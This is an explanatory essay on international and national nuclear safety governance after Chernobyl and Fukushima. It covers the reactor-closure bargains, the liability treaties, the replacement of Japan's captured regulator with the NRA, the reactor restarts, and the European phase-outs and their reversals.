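The IAEA's board adopted the Action Plan on Nuclear Safety by consensus on 13 September 2011. According to Claims Journal's *Nuclear Agency's Board Adopts Safety Plan* (2011), Canada told the board that people would see the plan as "a timid response", and Germany, Australia, Singapore and New Zealand were also unhappy with it. Energy Daily's *Post Fukushima UN action plan approved* reports that Switzerland called it a considerable step backwards from what many states had wanted in June. None of these states blocked the plan, and any that wanted more reviews had little to gain by stopping the plan's voluntary ones.

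### The Swiss amendment

Switzerland tried again in December 2013, this time by proposing an amendment to article 18 of the Convention on Nuclear Safety, which covers design and construction. According to the IAEA's *Summary Report* (2015), the amendment would have required states to design and build plants with the aim of preventing accidents and, if one happened, avoiding releases that cause long-term contamination outside the plant. States would also have had to use these aims to identify and carry out "appropriate safety improvements" at existing plants.

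Most governments could accept the first sentence, since the latest designs already had such features. Opponents objected to the second because, although the amendment did not demand any particular device, they feared that it would eventually force older plants to close. Some new reactors, for example, have a "core catcher", a structure under the vessel that holds and cools melted fuel. Fitting one under a 1970s reactor would be extremely expensive, if it were possible at all. More than half of the world's 438 reactors were at least 30 years old.

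The United States led the opposition to Switzerland's amendment. A senior State Department official told Reuters that Switzerland was "trying to drop a Ferrari engine into a Volkswagen", as Dahl reports in *US, Europeans row over post-Fukushima nuclear safety step*. The official warned that the dispute would divide the parties and distract them from practical work. The Americans also argued that the amendment would take years to come into force and that some states might never ratify it.

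Russia and Canada also opposed the amendment, although Russia had asked for compulsory standards in 2011 and Canada had called the voluntary plan timid. A compulsory review would at worst have embarrassed them, but the amendment might have forced them to rebuild or close reactors.

European governments overwhelmingly supported the amendment, partly because it would have cost them less. For years they had made plant owners upgrade old reactors, and the European Union had adopted a similar rule for its members in July 2014. American regulators had preferred cheaper measures. According to industry estimates in Bloomberg's *Swiss Abandon Nuclear-Safety Push Amid U.S.-Russian Opposition*, French spending on safety upgrades was about four times that of American companies. Hibbs adds that reactor manufacturers lobbied their governments to keep new requirements from favouring a competitor's design.

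Some supporters, such as Singapore, had no reactors. Singapore's ambassador argued at the final conference that nuclear safety concerned every state because accidents could quickly cross borders (Foo (2015), in *Statement by Mr Foo Kok Jwee, Ambassador and Resident Representative of Singapore*).

The treaty allowed the parties to adopt an amendment by a two-thirds majority, or 52 of the 77, if they could not reach consensus. Then 58 parties would have had to ratify it, and it would have bound only those that did. The United States could have declined to ratify, but older American reactors would then have openly fallen short of a standard that much of the world had accepted. The preparatory group decided to work by consensus, which gave every opponent a veto. Its Argentine chairman, Rafael Grossi, warned against creating a two-tier system.

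On 9 February 2015 the parties unanimously adopted the Vienna Declaration on Nuclear Safety in place of the amendment. It contains the Swiss aims for new plants and calls for regular safety assessments and timely "reasonably practicable or achievable" improvements at existing ones. That added little to article 6, which had used the words "reasonably practicable" since 1994. The declaration is not legally binding, but the parties agreed to report on how they applied it and discuss this at their next review meeting.

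Hans Wanner, the head of the Swiss nuclear regulator ENSI, called the outcome a success for Switzerland in his agency's announcement, *International community adopts Swiss idea for improving nuclear power plant safety*. But in another statement, quoted by Bloomberg, he said that the goal of improving safety worldwide "wasn't achieved" and that the resistance was mainly political. The second statement is closer to the truth, since Switzerland had set out to create a legal duty and did not get one. France's regulator made the same complaint.

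### How outsiders got reactors closed

Foreign governments got some Soviet-designed reactors closed by offering money and European Union membership, without any general safety treaty.

The concern was mainly with the RBMK, the type that exploded at Chernobyl, and the VVER-440/230, an early pressurised-water reactor with no full containment and weak emergency cooling. Germany shut four VVER-440/230s at Greifswald in 1990, after reunification brought them under West German safety rules. Bulgaria, Czechoslovakia and Lithuania could not give up their plants so easily, because they had few other sources of electricity.

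Money alone achieved little at first. In 1993 Bulgaria accepted 24 million ecus (the euro's predecessor) from an international fund for urgent repairs at Kozloduy. In return it agreed to close the plant's four oldest reactors by the end of 1998, provided it had replacement power, but it missed that date. In October 1999 the European Commission recommended opening EU membership talks with Bulgaria only if the government set acceptable closure dates by the end of the year. In November Bulgaria agreed to a timetable for closing the first two reactors, and it later accepted 2006 for the other two.

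Lithuania and Slovakia made similar commitments, and the Union wrote the closure dates into the three countries' accession treaties. It also helped pay for dismantling the reactors and developing other energy supplies. The European Court of Auditors put the Union's total contribution at €3.8 billion for 1999 to 2020.

| Plant | Reactors closed | Year country joined the EU | EU aid, 1999–2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
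| Ignalina, Lithuania | One in 2004, one in 2009 | 2004 | €1.8 billion |
| Kozloduy, Bulgaria | Two in 2002, two in 2006 | 2007 | €1.2 billion |
| Bohunice, Slovakia | One in 2006, one in 2008 | 2004 | €0.8 billion |

The aid did not cover everything. In 2016 the auditors estimated that dismantling the eight reactors would cost at least €5.7 billion, or about twice that if final disposal of the waste is included. Lithuania also lost a plant that had supplied around 70 per cent of its electricity and began importing more than half of what it used.

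Many people in these countries thought the bargain unfair. The Union had no detailed reactor safety standards of its own when it set the conditions, so candidates could not keep their reactors open by meeting them. Bulgaria had spent heavily on improving Kozloduy's third and fourth reactors, and an IAEA mission in 2002 found that it had corrected many of their faults, but both still had to close. In a 2008 referendum, almost 90 per cent of Lithuanian voters wanted to keep Ignalina running longer, but turnout was just under half, so the result was not valid.

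The countries kept their commitments to close reactors even after they had joined and the European Union could no longer threaten to refuse them membership. In January 2009 a dispute between Russia and Ukraine cut off gas to much of eastern Europe, and Slovakia's government decided to restart the Bohunice reactor it had closed days earlier. The Commission warned that this would break the accession treaty. Slovakia did not restart the reactor, and gas deliveries soon resumed.

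Ukraine had no prospect of early membership, so the Group of Seven (G7) leading industrial democracies had to rely on money. Three reactors at Chernobyl had gone back into service after the accident. Ukraine's parliament had voted to close the plant by 1993 but reversed the decision when the country ran short of energy. One reactor had already shut down permanently after a fire in 1991.

In December 1995 Ukraine, the G7 and the European Commission signed a memorandum under which the Chernobyl plant would close by 2000. The accompanying package was worth about $2.3 billion, roughly $500 million of it in grants and the rest in loans. Ukraine closed another of the plant's reactors in 1996, but argued that it needed help to finish two reactors elsewhere before it could do without Chernobyl's last one. On 7 December 2000 the European Bank for Reconstruction and Development approved a $215 million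 loan towards the two new reactors, and eight days later Ukraine shut Chernobyl down. It later rejected the terms of the loan and finished the two reactors largely with its own money. Foreign donors also paid most of the roughly €2 billion cost of making Chernobyl's wrecked fourth reactor safer, which included building a steel arch over the ruins.

Armenia turned down a similar bargain. It had closed its two old VVER reactors after a 1988 earthquake, then restarted one in 1995 during a severe power shortage. The European Union offered €100 million towards closing it, but Armenia judged that this would not cover replacement power, and the reactor still runs. Russia also kept its RBMKs running and had closed only the oldest by the early 2020s. Outside pressure worked where a government valued the benefits of agreeing more than its reactors.

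### Why the Soviet Union paid nothing abroad

Chernobyl's fallout made milk, vegetables and meat unsaleable in much of Europe. The 1991 GAO report puts compensation to farmers at more than $100 million in West Germany, nearly $70 million in Austria and about $10 million each in Britain and Hungary. Those governments paid the compensation themselves, and the Soviet Union paid other countries nothing.

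When the Chernobyl accident happened, two treaties on nuclear liability existed, but the Soviet Union had joined neither. These were the Paris Convention of 1960, mainly for western Europe, and the Vienna Convention of 1963, which was open to any state. Both make the operator of a plant liable even if nobody can prove that it was at fault. In exchange, they allow states to cap the operator's liability, and they normally require victims to sue in the country where the accident happened.

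A government could still have argued that general international law forbids a state to let activities on its territory cause serious damage abroad. Several governments considered claims against the Soviet Union, but none brought one. The Soviet Union did not accept the compulsory jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice, so no obvious court could hear the case. Lawyers also disagreed about whether a state had to pay for any damage or only for damage caused by its own carelessness. Governments with reactors also had reason to avoid setting a precedent that could later be used against them.

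The losses would also have been difficult to prove. Hans Blix of the IAEA told the 1986 special session that Britain and Sweden allowed 2,000 becquerels of iodine-131 in milk, Hungary 500, Austria 370 and the West German state of Hesse only 20. A farmer whose milk contained 400 becquerels could sell it in Hungary but not in Austria. The Soviet Union could have blamed an Austrian farmer's loss on Austria's stricter limit.

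The Soviet Union had paid for earlier radioactive contamination abroad in a case where a treaty applied. In 1978 its satellite Cosmos 954, which carried a small reactor, broke up over northern Canada and scattered radioactive debris. Both countries belonged to a 1972 convention on damage from space objects. Canada claimed about C$6 million, and in 1981 the Soviet Union settled for C$3 million without admitting liability.

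### The liability treaties of 1988 and 1997

West Germany and Britain called for a worldwide liability system at the 1986 session, and Austria proposed in a draft resolution that the IAEA start negotiations. The first result was the Joint Protocol of 1988, which linked the Paris and Vienna conventions. Before then, victims in a country that belonged to one convention could not normally claim under the other for an accident in one of its member countries. The protocol removed that barrier between the states that joined it, but it did not cover states outside both conventions or raise the liability amounts.

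The Vienna Convention let a state limit an operator's liability to as little as $5 million at the 1963 price of gold, which was worth about $50 million in 1986. Even if the Soviet Union had been a party, $50 million would have covered little more than a quarter of the $190 million that the four governments in the GAO report paid their farmers.

In 1997 governments agreed on a protocol that raised the minimum liability limit under the Vienna Convention to 300 million special drawing rights (a unit based on several currencies), or roughly $400 million. It also extended the deadline for claims over death or injury from 10 years to 30, which matters because cancers can take decades to appear. Besides injuries and lost property, victims can claim for the cost of restoring the environment and of reasonable measures to prevent damage. The protocol came into force in 2003, but few countries with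 large nuclear industries have joined it.

A second treaty of 1997, the Convention on Supplementary Compensation, adds a fund to which all its members contribute after a major accident. Each contributes mainly according to its nuclear capacity, at 300 drawing rights per megawatt of reactor heat. For a country with ten reactors of 3,000 megawatts each, that part comes to

10 × 3,000 × 300 = 9 million drawing rights

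Half of the fund is reserved for victims outside the country where the accident happened. The United States joined in 2008, but the treaty took effect only in April 2015, after Japan joined.

These sums would still cover only a small part of a severe accident. Compensation for Fukushima has passed ¥10 trillion, more than 100 times the new minimum. Japan's law set no limit on the operator's liability, but the operator could pay only because the state advanced the money. Austria has ratified none of the nuclear liability treaties. Instead, a 1999 law lets victims sue for uncapped damages in Austrian courts, though they might struggle to collect from a foreign operator.

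Russia joined the original Vienna Convention in 2005 but not the Joint Protocol or the 1997 treaties. If fallout from a Russian plant ruined crops in Poland, which belongs to the Vienna Convention, Polish farmers could claim under it in a Russian court. Sweden belongs to the Paris Convention, so Swedish farmers would have no treaty claim against the Russian operator, as they had none in 1986.

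## Fukushima and the replacement of Japan's nuclear regulator

After Fukushima, Switzerland could not persuade other governments to hold old reactors to new standards. Japan required its own utilities to meet such standards and kept their reactors shut until they complied. It also abolished its nuclear regulator, which had often served the companies it was meant to supervise.

### A regulator inside the ministry that promoted nuclear power

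At the time of the Fukushima accident in March 2011, the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA) licensed and inspected Japan's reactors. It was part of the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI), which also planned the expansion of nuclear power. Officials rotated between NISA and other parts of METI every few years, so an inspector who caused trouble for a utility might soon work for the people whose policy he had obstructed. Some senior METI officials took jobs at utilities when they retired. A small Nuclear Safety Commission was responsible for checking NISA's work but could not give orders to the utilities.

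In late 2011, Japan's parliament, the Diet, set up the Fukushima Nuclear Accident Independent Investigation Commission (NAIIC), led by Kiyoshi Kurokawa, a professor of medicine. The commission interviewed more than 1,100 people and could ask the Diet to compel evidence. Its July 2012 report called the accident "profoundly manmade" and described regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it regulates. A later private inquiry, by the Investigation Commission on the Fukushima Nuclear Accident (2026), quotes NAIIC's finding that the plant's operator, Tokyo Electric Power (TEPCO), strongly influenced the regulatory agencies.

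NAIIC reported that in the early 1990s the Nuclear Safety Commission considered whether plants should prepare for a long loss of all electricity. It told the operators that they didn't need to, because such a loss was so unlikely, and then asked them to write the justification. After the attacks of September 2001, the American NRC ordered plants to prepare ways of cooling the fuel if an explosion or fire destroyed the normal systems. NISA learned of the order but did not tell the utilities. NAIIC thought the accident might have been preventable if TEPCO had taken the same measures.

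The cabinet's own inquiry, the Investigation Committee on the Accident at Fukushima Nuclear Power Stations, also examined the regulators and how far Japan had kept up with IAEA standards, according to the contents of its *Executive Summary of the Final Report* (2012).

In a preface to the English edition of NAIIC's report, Kurokawa blamed the accident on Japanese culture, including a habit of "reflexive obedience". Gerald Curtis, an American political scientist, objected that this excused the people who had made the decisions. Curtis had the stronger argument, because NAIIC's own examples involve ordinary motives, such as the utilities' fear of lawsuits and long shutdowns, and at least one other Japanese utility prepared much better for a tsunami.

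### The tsunami warnings

The ground around Fukushima Daiichi's first four reactors was 10 metres above sea level. The original design assumed a tsunami of 3.1 metres, and TEPCO had raised that to 6.1 metres by 2009. Several warnings suggested that this was too low:

- In July 2002 a government earthquake panel concluded that a large tsunami earthquake could happen anywhere along the trench off Japan's north-east coast. It put the chance at about 20 per cent in 30 years for the whole trench and 6 per cent for any particular stretch.
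- By 2006 NISA and TEPCO knew that a tsunami higher than the site could cut off all power.
- In 2008 TEPCO's engineers applied the panel's assumption to the plant and calculated a height of up to 15.7 metres. Sakae Muto, a senior nuclear executive, had the method referred to a civil engineering society for further study and did not start work on defences.
- In June 2009 the geologist Yukinobu Okamura told a NISA panel that the plant's review had ignored a huge tsunami of the year 869, which had left sand far inland.

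TEPCO gave NISA the 15.7-metre figure on 7 March 2011. Four days later, seawater reached about 15 metres above sea level around the reactor buildings.

In 2022 Japan's Supreme Court ruled, by three judges to one, that the state was not liable, because a seawall designed for the 2008 estimate would probably not have stopped the actual tsunami, which was larger and came from a different direction. That argument is reasonable for a wall, but the protection from watertight doors and generators on higher ground would have depended less on the direction of the waves. Farther south, the owner of the Tokai 2 plant had started to raise the wall around the plant's seawater pumps after a new estimate in 2007. The work was unfinished in 2011 and the plant lost one of its three emergency generators, but the other two kept the reactor cool. At Onagawa, closer to the earthquake, Tohoku Electric had built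 on ground nearly 15 metres above sea level.

Kohta Juraku and Shin-etsu Sugawara call the pattern in Japan's nuclear governance the "strategic overlooking" of uncomfortable knowledge. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier et al., 2025) cites their work and recommends that AI companies document their risk decisions in ways that prevent the same habit. TEPCO had documented its estimate, but it had no regulator that would demand the document and set a deadline for acting on it.

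### The new regulator and the standards of July 2013

In June 2012, shortly before NAIIC reported, the Diet passed a law creating the Nuclear Regulation Authority (NRA), which opened that September. The prime minister appoints its five commissioners with the Diet's consent, and the agency is attached to the environment ministry instead of METI. The law restricted staff from moving back to offices that promote nuclear power. Most of the original staff came from NISA, so the reform mainly changed their incentives.

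The law also let the NRA order backfits. Before 2011, new safety rules did not legally bind reactors that already had a licence. When the earthquake guidelines changed in 2006, NISA could only ask the utilities to recheck their plants, and TEPCO planned to finish as late as 2016. Under the new law, a reactor had to meet current standards or stay shut. Unlike the American NRC, the NRA doesn't have to show that a backfit is worth its cost.

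The standards that took effect in July 2013 required each owner to estimate the largest earthquake and tsunami that could plausibly hit its site and protect the plant against them. No important building could stand on a fault that might have moved in the past 120,000 to 130,000 years. Plants needed several independent sources of power and equipment for dealing with a melted core. Boiling-water reactors, the type at Fukushima, needed filtered vents, which release pressure from the containment while trapping most of the radioactive particles. Owners also had to build an antiterrorism facility from which staff could cool the reactor and protect the containment after an attack such as a deliberate plane crash, but they had extra years to finish it.

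The NRA enforced that last deadline. In March 2020 Kyushu Electric had to shut down a reactor at Sendai, in south-western Japan, because the facility was late.

Another rule limited reactors to 40 years of operation, with one extension of up to 20. In 2023 the Diet loosened the limit so that time spent idle for safety reviews or court orders no longer counts. A reactor that was idle for 12 years for such reasons can therefore run until 72 years after it began operating, if it passes its checks. One of the NRA's five commissioners, the geologist Akira Ishiwatari, voted against the change because he saw no new scientific reason for it.

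### Takahama, from application to restart

All of Japan's reactors closed after the accident, though no single order closed them all. Each had to stop about every 13 months for inspection, and local governments would not agree to a restart. The last reactor stopped in May 2012. Two at Oi ran from July 2012 under interim rules, to prevent power cuts around Osaka, and closed again in September 2013. Japan then had no nuclear power for almost two years.

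Kansai Electric applied to restart units 3 and 4 at Takahama, on the Sea of Japan coast, the day the new standards took effect. During the review, the company raised the ground acceleration the plant had to withstand from 550 to 700 gal (about 0.7 times the acceleration of gravity). The NRA approved the basic safety plan in February 2015, but it still had to check the detailed design and operating rules and inspect the finished work.

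In practice, the company also needed the consent of the town of Takahama and the governor of Fukui Prefecture, although no law gives them a veto. Utilities seek this consent because of safety agreements and custom, and no company has wanted to restart a reactor against a governor's wishes. Both had consented by 22 December 2015.

Residents had meanwhile sued to block the restart. Japanese judges can stop a reactor if they find that it threatens the plaintiffs' lives or health, even if the regulator has approved it. In April 2015 the Fukui District Court barred the restart and called the NRA's standards too lenient. Different judges at the same court lifted the ban on 24 December, and unit 3 restarted in January 2016.

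Unit 3 ran for less than six weeks. Neighboring Shiga Prefecture had no say over the restart, although its Lake Biwa supplies drinking water to millions of people. Some Shiga residents sued, and on 9 March 2016 the Otsu District Court barred Kansai Electric from operating either unit. The judges thought the company had not shown that the plant was safe, and they also doubted the evacuation plans. The company shut down unit 3 the next day. Unit 4 had already stopped because of a fault. The Osaka High Court overturned the order a year later, and both reactors were running again by June 2017, nearly four years after the application.

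The injunctions gave people outside the host prefecture a way to be heard, but they also made whether a reactor could operate depend on which judges decided the case. In December 2017 the Hiroshima High Court stopped a reactor at Ikata because of the risk from a volcano about 130 kilometres away. In September 2018 another judge at the same court allowed it to restart.

### Fifteen restarts out of 54

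Japan had 54 reactors before the accident, of which 15 have restarted, according to Yamaguchi (2026), in *Reactor reboot at world's largest nuclear plant highlights flaws*. A November report, UA.News' *TEPCO delays reactor restart at world’s largest nuclear plant*, puts the number that remain at 33, with seven going through approval. That gives

54 − 33 = 21 scrapped

33 − 15 = 18 still idle

Ten of the 21 reactors were TEPCO's, at Fukushima Daiichi and neighbouring Fukushima Daini. Most of the others were old or small, and their owners decided the upgrades would not be worth the cost.

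The NRA has formally rejected only one application. In November 2024 it refused to let Tsuruga 2 restart, because it could not rule out an active fault under the reactor. Some other reviews have taken many years. Hokkaido Electric waited 12 years for approval of Tomari 3, which it expects to restart in 2027.

In January 2026 it emerged that Chubu Electric had falsified earthquake data for its Hamaoka plant. The NRA's review had missed this and broadly accepted the company's earthquake estimate in 2023, and the NRA began to investigate only after a tip-off. In July the NRA announced that the company had tried to cover up evidence during the investigation, according to *Japan's Nuclear Power Plants in 2026* (2026), a timeline by Nippon.com. In September Chubu's president and chairman announced their resignations, and the company withdrew its application for two reactors. The penalty was severe,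 but the new regulator still depends heavily on figures that the utilities supply.

The largest test of the new system is TEPCO's Kashiwazaki-Kariwa plant in Niigata Prefecture, the world's biggest nuclear plant. The NRA approved units 6 and 7 in 2017. In 2021 it barred TEPCO from moving fuel there because of security failures, including an employee's use of a colleague's identity card to enter the control room. It lifted the ban at the end of 2023. Niigata's governor, Hideyo Hanazumi, consented to the restart in November 2025, and TEPCO restarted unit 6 in January 2026, the company's first reactor to restart since the accident.

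Niigata had asked the national government about seven matters, including evacuation. The NRA does not approve evacuation plans, whereas American plants need plans that the federal government has reviewed. By November 2026, the reactor had been in commercial operation for seven months. Work had begun at 24 of about 50 planned shelters by then, but the authorities had not finished any of the 88 planned improvements to evacuation roads, according to 日本時事新聞's *柏崎刈羽原発の再稼働で新潟県が確認した7項目、国が進捗を報告 避難路88か所は完了なし* (2026).

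TEPCO may have to stop unit 6 again, because the reactor cannot keep running unless its antiterrorism facility is ready by April 2031, according to Jiji Press' *TEPCO Delays Antiterror Facility Completion at Niigata N-Plant*. TEPCO's provisional completion date was September 2031, but on 26 November 2026 it said that it would revise the schedules for units 6 and 7, partly because of uneven concrete (HeadTopics, *柏崎刈羽原発6・7号機のテロ対策施設、東電が工事工程見直し 新たな完了時期は未定*). Unit 7 cannot restart until its own facility is finished, and TEPCO now aims for April 2031. Storage is another limit, as Yamaguchi reports that unit 6's pool for used fuel is 88 per cent full.

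### What the shutdown cost

Utilities replaced the lost nuclear power mainly with imported gas, coal and oil. METI put the cost at about ¥3.1 trillion a year from 2011 to 2014, or roughly ¥24,000 a year for each person in Japan. Unusually high oil prices added to the cost. Household electricity prices rose by 38 per cent in the Tokyo region between January 2011 and December 2014, and by 29 per cent around Osaka.

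*The Unintended Effects from Halting Nuclear Power Production* (Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi, 2019) argues that these prices caused deaths because households heated their homes less. The economists used monthly data from 2007 to 2014 for 21 large cities. They could compare cities because prices had moved together across Japan before the accident, then rose by different amounts at different times.

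They first estimated that a 10 per cent price increase reduced household electricity use by about 3 per cent two months later, once people had seen their bills. They then tested whether cold weather killed more people when electricity was dearer. With only one temperature band, their model is

log M = αT + δ log P + λ(T × log P) + controls

where M is a city's monthly death rate, T is the number of hours below freezing in that month and the one before, and P is the electricity price two months earlier. The controls allow for seasons, national trends and changes in each city from year to year. If λ is positive, cold is deadlier when electricity costs more. Each hour below freezing raised the monthly death rate by about 0.028 per cent, and a 10 per cent price increase added about 0.01 percentage points to that. The extra deaths were mostly from heart and circulatory disease.

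Neidell and colleagues calculated that the price increases caused 320 deaths a year in the 21 cities, or 1,280 over four years. These cities have 28 per cent of Japan's population, so the national figure would be

1,280 ÷ 0.28 ≈ 4,600 deaths

The three economists compare this with 1,232 deaths from the evacuation and a projected 130 from radiation, for a total of 1,362. The estimate for the 21 cities alone is slightly lower, so the claim that higher electricity prices killed more people than the accident depends on extrapolating to the rest of the country. They acknowledge this in a research brief, *Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle*, writing that deaths from higher prices "likely outnumber" those from the accident if the whole country resembles their sample.

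It may not. The economists' figures show that Sapporo, in the far north, had about 2,000 hours below freezing a year, compared with 43 in the Tokyo region's cities. Sapporo has only about a twentieth of the sample's people but roughly 60 per cent of their freezing hours, and probably a similar share of the estimated deaths. Many homes there burn kerosene for heat. The effect of prices persists when the economists leave out the northern cities, but the number of deaths would be much smaller. But much of rural northern Japan is also cold and lies outside the sample.

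They also attribute the entire price increase to the shutdown, but prices rose by 14 per cent even in Okinawa, which had no reactors. If the shutdown caused only 60 per cent of the increase elsewhere, the national estimate falls to about 2,700. That may be too low, because Okinawa generated nearly all its electricity from fossil fuels and was more exposed to fuel prices. Even so, it is close to the number of hardship deaths that Fukushima Prefecture has certified, which is more than 2,300 and includes people displaced by the tsunami.

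A 2021 version of the study passed peer review at the *Journal of Health Economics*. Guojun He and Takanao Tanaka found that energy-saving campaigns in Japan raised deaths in hot weather, whereas Neidell and colleagues found no clear effect of electricity prices on deaths in hot weather. Expensive electricity probably killed at least several hundred people, but it is less certain that it killed more than the accident did.

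Even if it did, this would not prove that the shutdown was a mistake. The shutdown was meant to prevent another accident, which could have been much worse, and the study does not estimate that risk. The study also leaves out deaths from the extra air pollution, and counting them would make the shutdown look more harmful.

### The same facts in America and Europe

On 12 March 2012 the NRC issued three orders to American plants. The first required owners to keep the fuel cool through a long loss of power, first with installed equipment, then with portable pumps and generators stored on site, and finally with help from outside. The industry set up depots in Memphis and Phoenix that can send equipment to any plant within about a day. Another order required stronger vents on containments like those at Fukushima, and the third required reliable water-level gauges in used-fuel pools. Owners had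 until the end of 2016 to meet most of these requirements, and their reactors kept running in the meantime.

The NRC treated the backup equipment and the vents as necessary for adequate protection, so it did not have to weigh their cost. Its staff also recommended filters on the vents in 2012, but the commissioners decided not to require them. In 2019 the commissioners voted 3 to 2 to drop a proposed requirement that plants protect the backup equipment against newly calculated floods and earthquakes, and the NRC handled those hazards plant by plant instead. Japan required both the filters and the protection against updated hazards before plants could restart.

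The European Union used "stress tests" to estimate how far an earthquake, flood or loss of power could exceed a plant's design before the fuel melted. Owners assessed their own plants, national regulators checked the assessments, and teams from other countries reviewed the results in 2012. Switzerland and Ukraine also took part. The European Commission reported that 54 of the 145 reactors had not used its preferred standard for calculating earthquake risk, and that 32 lacked filtered vents. The Commission could not order repairs, and no country closed a reactor because of the results, though Germany had already decided in 2011 to give up nuclear power. France's regulator went furthest. It required every plant to have a "hardened core" of equipment that could survive extreme events, and it required a national team that could reach a damaged plant within 24 hours.

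The European Commission estimated that upgrading all 132 of the EU's reactors would cost €10–25 billion in total. Japan spent about €25 billion every year on replacing its nuclear power. It could have saved much of that money by letting its safer plants run during the upgrades, as America and Europe did. But that required a regulator to decide which plants were safe enough, and in 2011 the regulator was still NISA.

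## National decisions to close reactors, and their reversals

Germany closed eight reactors in the months after Fukushima and finished closing the rest in 2023. France, which had the same information about the accident and more than three times as many reactors, has closed two since. A phase-out is a national decision to close existing reactors by set dates and build no new ones. Governments also use the word for weaker decisions, such as Switzerland's, which bans new reactors but sets no closing dates for existing ones.

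| Country | Accident before the decision | Decision | Legal instrument | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Austria | None | Never start its only plant (1978) | Referendum, then a statute | Ban in force |
| Sweden | Three Mile Island | Close all reactors by 2010 (1980) | Advisory referendum, then a vote of parliament | Six reactors running, new ones planned |
| Italy | Chernobyl | Give up nuclear power (1987) | Referendum repealing parts of existing laws | No reactors |
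| Italy | Fukushima | Drop plans for new plants (2011) | Referendum repealing a newer law | Parliament voted in September 2026 to allow new plants |
| Germany | Fukushima | Close all reactors by the end of 2022 (2011) | Amended Atomic Energy Act | Last reactors closed in April 2023 |
| Switzerland | Fukushima | Build no new reactors (2011, confirmed 2017) | Energy law approved by referendum | Four reactors running, vote due on lifting the ban |
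| Belgium | None close in time | Close each reactor after 40 years (2003) | Statute | Statute repealed in 2025, two reactors running |
| Taiwan | Fukushima | Close all reactors by 2025 (2016) | Electricity law, then expiry of licences | None running, restarts planned |
| France | Chernobyl, Fukushima | Continue | None needed | 57 reactors running, six more planned |
| Britain | Chernobyl, Fukushima | Continue | None needed | Two large plants under construction |
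| China | Fukushima | Pause approvals, then expand | Cabinet decision | About 30 reactors under construction |

### Austria, Sweden and Italy

Austria voted against nuclear power before any of the three accidents. Its government had finished a plant at Zwentendorf, on the Danube, and in November 1978 the chancellor, Bruno Kreisky, asked voters whether to start it up. They refused by 50.5 per cent to 49.5, a margin of fewer than 30,000 votes. Kreisky had hinted that he would resign if he lost, which gave some of his opponents a reason to vote no that had little to do with reactors. Parliament banned nuclear power a month later, and Chernobyl later made the ban very hard to challenge.

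Nuclear power had already helped to bring down one Swedish government and divide the next before the Three Mile Island accident. The Social Democrats had resisted a referendum but agreed to one within days of the accident. In March 1980 voters chose among three options, all of which would eventually end nuclear power. The two more gradual options, which together won 58 per cent of the vote, let the industry finish the reactors it was building. Parliament then set 2010 as the closing date. Under the phase-out, the number of reactors in service first doubled, from six at the time of the vote to twelve by 1985.

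In November 1987, a year and a half after Chernobyl, Italians voted on whether to repeal legal provisions on the state's power to choose sites for nuclear plants, payments to towns that accepted them, and the national utility's part in nuclear projects abroad. Italian voters can only repeal laws, not write them, and none of the three questions proposed closing a plant. Large majorities voted for repeal on all three. The government took the result as a rejection of nuclear power, and the last plant closed in 1990. Reactors had supplied less than 5 per cent of Italy's electricity, so the loss was easy to replace.

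Silvio Berlusconi's government passed a law in 2009 to revive Italy's nuclear industry, and opponents had already secured a referendum on it when the Fukushima accident happened. Berlusconi suspended the plans and tried to have the vote cancelled, saying openly that a vote so soon after the accident would block nuclear power for many years. The referendum went ahead in June 2011, and 94 per cent of those who took part voted to repeal the law.

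### Germany's first phase-out and its extension

The German anti-nuclear movement began in the early 1970s. In 1975 protesters occupied the site of a planned reactor at Wyhl, in the south-west, and the reactor was never built. Activists from the movement helped found the Green Party, which entered the federal parliament in 1983. After Chernobyl the Social Democrats also committed to ending nuclear power.

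The two parties formed a government in 1998 and negotiated with the utilities for almost two years. Under the agreement of June 2000, which became law in April 2002, each reactor received a fixed amount of electricity that it could still produce, based on about 32 years of operation. The total was 2,623 terawatt-hours from the start of 2000. At the fleet's output of about 165 terawatt-hours a year, that came to

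2,623 ÷ 165 ≈ 16 years

Output would fall as the older plants closed, so the last reactors would run until around 2022. Utilities could also transfer allowances from older plants to newer ones. They accepted the deal because it protected their plants from earlier closure. The Stade plant closed in 2003 and Obrigheim in 2005.

Angela Merkel's coalition of Christian Democrats and Free Democrats, which took office in 2009, thought the schedule for closing reactors was too fast. In autumn 2010 it extended the operating lives of the seven oldest reactors by eight years and those of the other ten by fourteen. The government called nuclear power a bridge to renewable energy and taxed the utilities' nuclear fuel in return. The extension took effect on 14 December 2010. Opposition parties challenged it in the Constitutional Court, and campaigners planned a human chain from the Neckarwestheim plant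 to Stuttgart, 45 kilometres away, for 12 March 2011. About 60,000 people joined the chain, on the day of the first explosion at Fukushima Daiichi.

### From the suspension to the law of 2011

On 14 March 2011 Merkel suspended the extension for three months. The next day she and the premiers of the states with nuclear plants agreed to take the seven oldest reactors off the grid for the same period. An eighth, Krümmel, was already shut because of technical faults.

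Merkel, who had trained as a physicist, said the accident had changed her view of the risk because it had happened in a country as technically advanced as Japan. She also had an electoral motive, because Baden-Württemberg, which her party had governed since 1953, was to vote on 27 March. On the day the suspension was announced, her economics minister reportedly told industrialists that the coming state elections had put pressure on the government. A newspaper published the minutes ten days later, and the industry federation claimed that they misreported him. Her party still lost power there, and the Greens, who won 24 per cent of the vote, soon led a state government for the first time.

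Merkel asked two bodies for advice. The Reactor Safety Commission, a panel of engineers, found in May that German plants were better protected against flooding and power loss than Fukushima Daiichi had been. Klaus Töpfer, a former environment minister, and Matthias Kleiner, head of the main research funding agency, led the other body, a new Ethics Commission. Its 17 members included churchmen, scientists, politicians, a union leader and the chairman of a chemicals company, but nobody from a nuclear utility.

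Members of Germany's Ethics Commission disagreed about how to judge nuclear risk. Some thought the worst possible accident was so large and so hard to bound that no comparison with other energy sources could justify the risk. Others wanted to weigh nuclear power against the harm done by coal and gas. The commission's report reconciled them by arguing that both positions led to closure if Germany could replace its reactors with less dangerous sources. It recommended a nuclear exit within ten years. The argument therefore depended on what replaced the reactors, which for most of the following decade was largely coal.

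On 30 June 2011 the Bundestag voted for the phase-out by 513 to 79. Most of the opponents belonged to the Left Party, which wanted a faster phase-out. The eight reactors that were already shut could not restart, and the other nine had to close by fixed dates, the last at the end of 2022. The 2002 law's schedule, which the extension had replaced, would have ended at about the same time, so the main changes from that law were that eight reactors closed sooner and fixed dates replaced allowances.

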